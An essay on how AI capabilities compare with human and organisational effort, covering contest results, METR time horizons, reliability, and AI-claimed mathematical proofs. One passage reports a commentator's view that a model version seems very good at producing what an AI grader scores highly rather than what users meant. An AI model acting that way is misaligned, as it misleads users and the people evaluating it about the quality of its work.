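The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) sets university students harder and more varied tasks. At the 2025 final, teams of three had five hours to write programs for 12 problems, and an automatic judge ran each program on hidden test cases. A system of models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, solved all 12 under the same time limit, while the best human team solved 11. The system solved 11 problems on its first submission and the hardest on its ninth.

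None of the human teams solved Problem C, so pooling the answers of all 139 teams would also have given 11 solved problems. The software therefore did better than all the teams combined. The teams' combined result is still a long way from humanity's best effort, because the contestants were students, the teams weren't allowed to work together, and each team had one computer while OpenAI could use a data centre.

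FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of problems that mathematicians write for it, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has problems close to the difficulty of research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected errors in the benchmark and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and had access to most of the original Tier 4 problems, though Epoch held some back. Neither the changes to the benchmark nor OpenAI's involvement could plausibly account for such a large rise.

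Tier 4 has no human score to compare with Astra's. The natural comparison is with the group of mathematicians who wrote the problems. Each can answer their own, but few could answer most of the others, which come from distant fields. Astra can probably solve a wider range of such problems than any individual, but the mathematicians as a group had answers to all of them before Astra did.

ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's test of game-like puzzles, gives the player no instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished the level, which roughly represents an average person. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

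Astra has two scores on the test, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses, the software that shows a model each situation and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best Standard score.

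An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with retained reasoning and condensed histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. For a comparison with people, 99.9% may be the fairer figure, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

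The 99.9% run was still expensive, at $18,817. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they tried, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games behave predictably and have fixed goals. Astra did invent its own compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves, which is a small step towards inventing concepts, though only for goals that people had set.

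### Measuring tasks by how long people take

A benchmark percentage is a poor guide to how much work a system can take over. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring ability in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

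1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it has to rely on an expert's estimate instead.
2. It gives an AI model the same tasks, six times each, with tools for carrying them out.
3. It fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
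4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The two hours refer to the time needed by one professional with about five years' experience who is new to the project. Someone who already knew the code would often be much faster.

The horizons have grown very quickly. The figures for the first four models below come from the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

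| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and more recently about every four months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026).

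METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has few. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for this length ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

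The rate of growth looks more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and bias the doubling time. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, is much more critical, arguing that the human sample is so small and unrepresentative that the results provide almost no evidence about the automation of work.

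### Reliability

Half the time is a low standard for most jobs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that reliability is the main weakness of today's AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. METR's curve allows a rough calculation of how much difference the standard makes. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

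where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, then $\beta$ is 1, and the curve implies the following.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
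| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | About 50 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 minutes |

The last two rows come from the formula alone. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But it finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the 99% horizon would mostly follow the 50% horizon with a delay. Growing from 10 minutes to 16 hours takes between six and seven doublings, which is a little over two years at a four-month doubling time and nearly four years at seven months.

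Repeated attempts help only when failures are partly due to luck. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, one attempt at each task would give 50% overall. Unlimited attempts, with a perfect way to identify the successes, would raise this only to 67%, because the model would still fail the third it always failed.

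### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic score. According to METR's own list, which Witkin quotes, the tasks differ from real work in that they involve no other people or AI agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a mistake. METR has also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

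Figures from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. (An agent is a model that can take a series of actions on its own, such as running programs and editing files.) Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on well over half of such tasks. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

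Naam estimates from these data that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for faulty tools and badly specified requests. His figure for Google is nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work might explain. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted, which is a more serious problem for anyone extrapolating the trend.

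Ability also varies between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, with less robust data. METR found that horizons in these areas showed similar exponential growth but had very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single figure of 16 hours therefore can't represent "virtually all tasks".

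Models are particularly weak at judgement. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is hard for people too, so the first result doesn't show how far the models lag behind them.

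The same unevenness appears within single models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews a November 2026 version of Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user meant.

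### From 16 hours to 200 million

It is tempting to extend METR's trend until it reaches the work of a large organisation. Take 10,000 experts who work on one problem for ten years, a group at the bottom of the range in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. At 2,000 hours a year each, they put in

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 2{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{8} \text{ person-hours}$$

A task of 200 million hours is 12.5 million times as long as one of 16 hours, or about 24 doublings. Software would reach that length in roughly 8 years if it doubled every four months, and in about 14 years if it doubled every seven. The same method gives a date for almost anything software is compared with.

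| Human effort | Doublings above 16 hours | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for ten years | 10 | 3.4 years | 6 years |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 24 | 8 years | 14 years |
| 4 billion workers for ten years | 42 | 14 years | 25 years |

If the table were reliable, task execution would pass the whole-species threshold well before 2060. Even a large error in the starting point would change that date little, since starting from Naam's 16 minutes instead of 16 hours adds only about six doublings, or two to three and a half years.

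The last two rows treat the labour of many people as one long task, which METR explicitly rejects. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The longest such task that one person could do in ten years is 20,000 hours, and the other 9,999 experts would mostly allow more tasks to be done at the same time.

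This could make the calculation too pessimistic about software. If the group's work divides neatly, copies with a horizon of 20,000 hours might be enough, and reaching that horizon would take only about ten doublings. But large projects seldom divide that way. The group's members have to agree on a plan, notice when two parts don't fit and drop approaches that aren't working. METR's original tasks didn't test this coordination, since none involved other agents.

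No one can check the upper part of the scale either. To time people on a task of 200 million person-hours, METR would have to pay 10,000 of them for ten years, which would cost about $10 billion even at $50 an hour. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 16 hours took about eight doublings, and the extrapolation to 10,000 experts requires three times as many. It also assumes that every doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that this assumption already fails within the measured range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length makes tasks hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how much harder each doubling is above 16 hours.

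A slight change in the trend would also change the answer greatly. If the next doubling takes four months and every later one takes the same time, 24 doublings take 8 years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, they take almost 30 years, and if each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about three.

There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their conclusion that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence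 METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### Porting Bun

A large engineering project shows what software can already do when a job is easy to divide and check. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and developed it with a small company over several years in a language called Zig. In 2026, AI agents working under a human supervisor ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days.

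The supervisor decided to port Bun, chose the new language, directed the agents and judged when the result was good enough. Earlier human work supplied much of what else the port needed. A port starts with a complete working program, so agents could find out almost everything the new version should do by looking at the old one. Bun's developers had also written a large collection of tests in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version with the same tests they had used for the Zig one.

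The comparison here is with a small software company, and it is informal because no team of people did the same port under the same conditions. Such a team would almost certainly have taken far longer than 11 days. METR would probably not count the whole port as one long task, since agents could translate many files at the same time. Even so, employers pay for a great deal of this kind of work, and a system doesn't need a time horizon of several years to do it. People had already designed Bun, which was a different kind of job because it required deciding what programmers lacked and how a new program could provide it.

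### No test against an organisation

METR compares a model with one professional, ARC-AGI-3 compares it with one member of the public, and the ICPC compares it with three students. No benchmark compares software with a research laboratory, a large company or the human species.

Whether a model outperforms people can depend on whether it is compared with an average team or with several teams' combined answers. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 mathematics students and specialists to work in eight teams on 23 of the easier FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved about 22% of the problems. The average team solved about 19%, but about 35% were solved by at least one team. Current models would do far better, but pooling answers is also the weakest way to combine people. The teams spent only a few hours on the problems and didn't exchange ideas with each other, whereas researchers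 in a field can spend years on a problem and recruit anyone they need.

A proper test would give a large problem to many copies of a system and to a large, well-run human organisation, with the same laboratories and deadline. The problem would have to be new, so that neither side could look up the answer, and important enough to justify the cost. The human side would also have to work without modern AI. It seems unlikely that anyone would pay for this, because ten thousand experts would have to give up their most useful tools for ten years while competitors elsewhere kept theirs.

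## What attempts at discovery have shown

An open research problem has no known answer, so solving one is better evidence about the ability to make discoveries than a benchmark score. AI systems solved many such problems in 2025 and 2026, most of them in mathematics. Several of the checks on these solutions relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The table applies the sorting test's three questions to the main cases.

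| Case | Who chose the problem? | Who supplied the concepts? | Who or what checked the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's algorithms (2025) | Google DeepMind's researchers and mathematicians | People, who also fixed the form of a solution | A scoring program that people wrote |
| 68 open problems of Paul Erdős (2026) | Erdős, then the mathematician Thomas Bloom | Mathematicians, though the AI could define new objects | Lean |
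| The Navier–Stokes equations (2026) | The Clay Mathematics Institute, then OpenAI | Mathematicians, with a dispute about how much the AI owed to recent work | Lean, with mathematicians still working through the paper |
| 372 open problems in mathematics (2026) | Mathematicians, then OpenAI | Mathematicians, though the AI could define new objects | Lean for about 42%, outside experts for some |
| Two questions in AI research (2026) | Human researchers | Human researchers | The same researchers, who rejected both results |

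People chose the problem in every case in the table. The cases differ mainly in how far the AI went beyond the concepts it started with and how well anyone has checked the result.

### A faster way to multiply

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, works like selective breeding for computer programs. People write a first program and a scoring function, a language model proposes changes, and the best-scoring versions become examples for the model in the next round.

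AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49. Programmers can apply AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, and its advantage over Strassen's grows with each level. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of the new method take (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's takes.

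Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the formulas, and nobody disputes that it works. DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Every problem came with a way to score solutions, so AlphaEvolve did not decide what was worth measuring, such as the number of multiplications.

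### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Bloom's website lists 1,217 mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). They have become a popular target for AI, though some claims of success have been wrong. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published.

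Epoch AI built a benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), to test such claims more rigorously. Bloom picked 68 problems that he considered especially hard and interesting from a set of 652 unsolved ones. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, they had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

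GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000. One of these three problems is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

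Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it could solve and failed in all 172 attempts on the others. If each of those 172 attempts had had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been about 97%. It seems that a few problems were manageable for Astra and the rest were nearly hopeless, so more attempts of the same kind would probably have added little.

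A stronger system later did better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026, and that a single release from OpenAI had solved many of them. The total counts solutions by anyone, human or AI, at any cost, so it isn't a benchmark score. But Astra had failed on each of the 12 additional problems two months earlier.

The benchmark may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean is a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

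### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity, and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof either that smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or that it can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time.

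OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that fluid flow under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the proof uses a smooth outside force, so it doesn't settle what happens without one, which is what most people mean by the problem. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem does allow a force in a proof of breakdown. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

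International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, after which another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. The agents worked about 880,000 hours in total, as many as one person works in 440 years. DeepMind's hypothetical group of experts also starts at about 10,000 members, so this is the closest thing yet to a trial of software at the scale of a large organisation, although the agents did not compete against a human group of that size.

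How much the agents found for themselves is in dispute. OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two posted their own proofs of breakdown for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says that an investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool, Codex. Even so, a laboratory can learn from a rumour which of many famous problems can now be solved, and choosing such a problem is part of discovery.

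Mathematicians mostly believe that the proof is correct, but a successful Lean check establishes only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't check the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, with a bad proof that factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra instead used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof, even though the argument it had been given was wrong.

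Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. The paper bounds one quantity using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it proves less. Another bound in the Lean code differs from the one in the paper and rests on a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code supports the theorem itself. But anyone who wants to check the written argument has to read its 166 pages.

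Few people have learned much from the proof so far. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. This matters because discovery, as defined earlier, has to produce something others can learn from, and a proof that only a machine can follow doesn't yet explain its answer to people.

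### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed.

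Some of these problems are among the most important in their fields. The Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that their real parts lie between 0 and 1, but had never ruled out a strip of fixed width within that range. The model's proof rules out everything above 7/8 and, by symmetry, everything below 1/8. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI did not get this result from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computing.

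OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for research mathematics.

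About 42% of the release came with a Lean proof, and the rest depends on the written arguments. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents an AI reviewing method that found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined, each claiming to solve a central problem. Human experts confirmed the mistakes. Mathematicians can often repair an error without losing the theorem, so the 11 results may still be true, but the mistakes are a good reason not to trust an unformalised manuscript on its own. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) judges that most of the 722 are unreadable and that a journal would reject them without review.

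Outside mathematicians have since done a good deal of checking. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (Cârstea and Oksanen, 2026) lists more than a dozen projects that formalise, check or extend the October results. Alex Kontorovich, for instance, wrote a direct Lean proof that the zeta function has no zeros above 11/12, a weaker version of OpenAI's claim. Others have compared the formal statements with the manuscripts, which matters because a formal proof can be valid but prove something other than what the manuscript claims.

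Cârstea and Oksanen worked on a theorem for which OpenAI had supplied no Lean proof. The theorem concerns whether measurements on the surface of a body, such as electrical ones, determine what is inside. OpenAI's version covers measurements on any patch of the surface for a very general class of shapes, while theirs covers only measurements over the whole surface of a solid ball. They fixed the formal statement on 8 October, before their AI tools began work, and then let the tools depart from OpenAI's argument. Their proof therefore confirms a special case of the theorem but not OpenAI's argument for the general one.

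As of November 2026, the results with Lean proofs were very probably true, provided the formal statements meant what mathematicians thought they meant, but many of the others still lacked outside confirmation. Human understanding of the proofs was even further behind. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human.

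OpenAI has also announced results that only a small group can check. On 26 October it said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until they release it, the announcement is weak evidence of what the model can discover.

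### An enzyme and two research questions

Evidence from outside mathematics is thinner. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected in a New York Times article that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, people chose the problem and supplied at least some of the evidence and concepts. Claude might still have added the step that made sense of the findings, or it might have added very little. Laboratory experiments can confirm what an enzyme does, but not who had the idea. Establishing that would take a full record of what the group gave Claude and what Claude produced before and after receiving it.

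Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used unpublished material to avoid this difficulty. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before the answers were public. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then assessed the results and rejected both. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

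Two cases are very few, and the judges may have favoured their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so a rejection doesn't mean the agents did worse than a typical research team would. The contrast is still informative. The agents could do the parts of the job where a computer gives immediate feedback, but fell short where someone had to judge what the results were worth.

The AI companies' own figures are more impressive, but they measure something narrower than the names suggest. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people set the priorities. In OpenAI's own measurements, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed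 successfully.

Anthropic said later that month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Here too, Claude works under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The 26% is also a share of the work rather than of the progress, so it could considerably overstate Claude's contribution if Claude leads every routine experiment and people lead the few that decide what the company tries next. Both definitions describe carrying out tasks, which could still speed up AI research.

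### Success inside existing frameworks

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still say that they do not show open-ended discovery, because people had already chosen the problems. Erdős wrote his problems down decades ago, and the Clay Institute published an exact statement of what would count as solving Navier–Stokes. The model received about 4,000 questions that mathematicians had already considered worth asking.

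The proofs give sceptics some support. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta-function paper includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveys the October release for new mathematical tools, but also has categories for established methods used in new settings and for uncited rediscoveries.

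An earlier batch of ten results had a similar problem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the main result for each problem in at least ten years. The paper puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

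King is optimistic about automated science, but he still considers it an unresolved problem how a machine could invent concepts that its designers did not specify. Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko faced the same problem. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that today's AI can carry out highly autonomous research and that people no longer necessarily make the main creative contribution. In his account, though, people still define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it.

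### Most human science is like this too

On the opposite reading, it seems unfair to call a machine's solution to a famous open problem mere task execution if the same solution would count as a great discovery for a person. Most scientists work on problems that others posed, use concepts they learned as students, and have their results judged by standards they did not set. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, but another person who proved it would still have become famous for the proof.

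Combining existing ideas can also be a discovery. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected papers on fish oil and blood thickness with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had linked fish oil to the disorder directly. The hypothesis was already implicit in the literature, but no person could read all of it. Software can read far more of it than any person can.

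Some of the new proofs also seem to go beyond combination. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm could decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to settle this by finding a certain kind of definition of the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody had found one. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof doesn't need such a definition. If the proof is right, that would be a real change of approach. The proof depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when they wrote.

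Other researchers are already building on the release. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the zeta-function bound to slightly below 7/8, with help from an OpenAI model. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) uses another result from the release to extend a classification in number theory. In that project a person posed the problem and made the main decisions, while Claude worked out the explicit argument, wrote the Lean files and drafted most of the text. The author relied on OpenAI's formal proof instead of its written one, so people can use a result before anyone has fully understood the explanation.

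The range of problems is also widening quickly. In October 2025 others had to correct OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems, and a year later its model was producing results across most areas of mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the results up to July 2026 as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

Both readings are partly right. The second is right that the definition of open-ended discovery excludes most of what working scientists do, so a system could take over most research without meeting the definition. But the exclusion is deliberate. A species whose members only solved problems they were given would eventually run out of good problems, and humanity as a whole has never had to rely on anyone else to supply them.

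These results are stronger evidence for a comparison with the whole species than any benchmark with a human baseline, because everyone who had tried these problems had failed. They do not show that a well-organised humanity could not have solved the problems. People had probably put little effort into most of the 372 problems, and they were often close to solving the famous ones. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof. In cases like this, software may have been a few years ahead of people. It also failed on more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

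### Tests that could separate the two readings

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, and seeing whether it finds the theory. This avoids the verifier gap, because a century of later physics has already shown that the theory was a good one.

The result would depend heavily on the cutoff date. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already described gravity through the curvature of space and time. A model that had read it would need to correct the equations, while a model with a cutoff of 1904 would first have to come up with special relativity. The prompt would matter just as much. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space would give away the main idea, and even asking only for a theory of gravity would tell the system which problem to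 work on. In a test of open-ended discovery, the system would have to notice by itself that Newton's theory needed replacing.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because the system might simply have learned too little in general. The surviving text from before 1915 is a small fraction of what developers use to train a modern model. A success could also be misleading, since a scanned book from 1900 may contain a preface from 1950, and one sentence about curved spacetime could spoil the experiment.

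Nobody seems to have run the test at close to full scale. The nearest attempt may be a family of small language models that researchers in Zurich trained from scratch on dated historical texts, one with a cutoff of 1913. They built the models to study how people of the time thought, and models that small are unlikely to produce new physics.

A less ambitious version is already possible. Every model has a cutoff date, so researchers can check whether it arrives at concepts that people introduced later. FrontierMath Erdős tests solutions this way, since none of its problems had a known solution before August 2026 and the models' training data ended earlier. To test concepts, researchers could give a model a field's literature up to the model's cutoff, ask what the field was missing, and compare the answer with the concepts specialists introduced over the next few years. The test could cover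 hundreds of modest concepts instead of one famous theory, so luck would matter less.

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how surprising a proof is, based on whether a search with a fixed budget could recover each step from the existing library of mathematics and the earlier steps. If the search could recover every step, the proof was routine. If it fails at one step and then easily recovers the rest, that step probably contains the new idea. The paper's example is a proof by Claude that at least two-thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. No automated prover had generated that proof, so the measurements came from a formal version of it rather than a record of the search.

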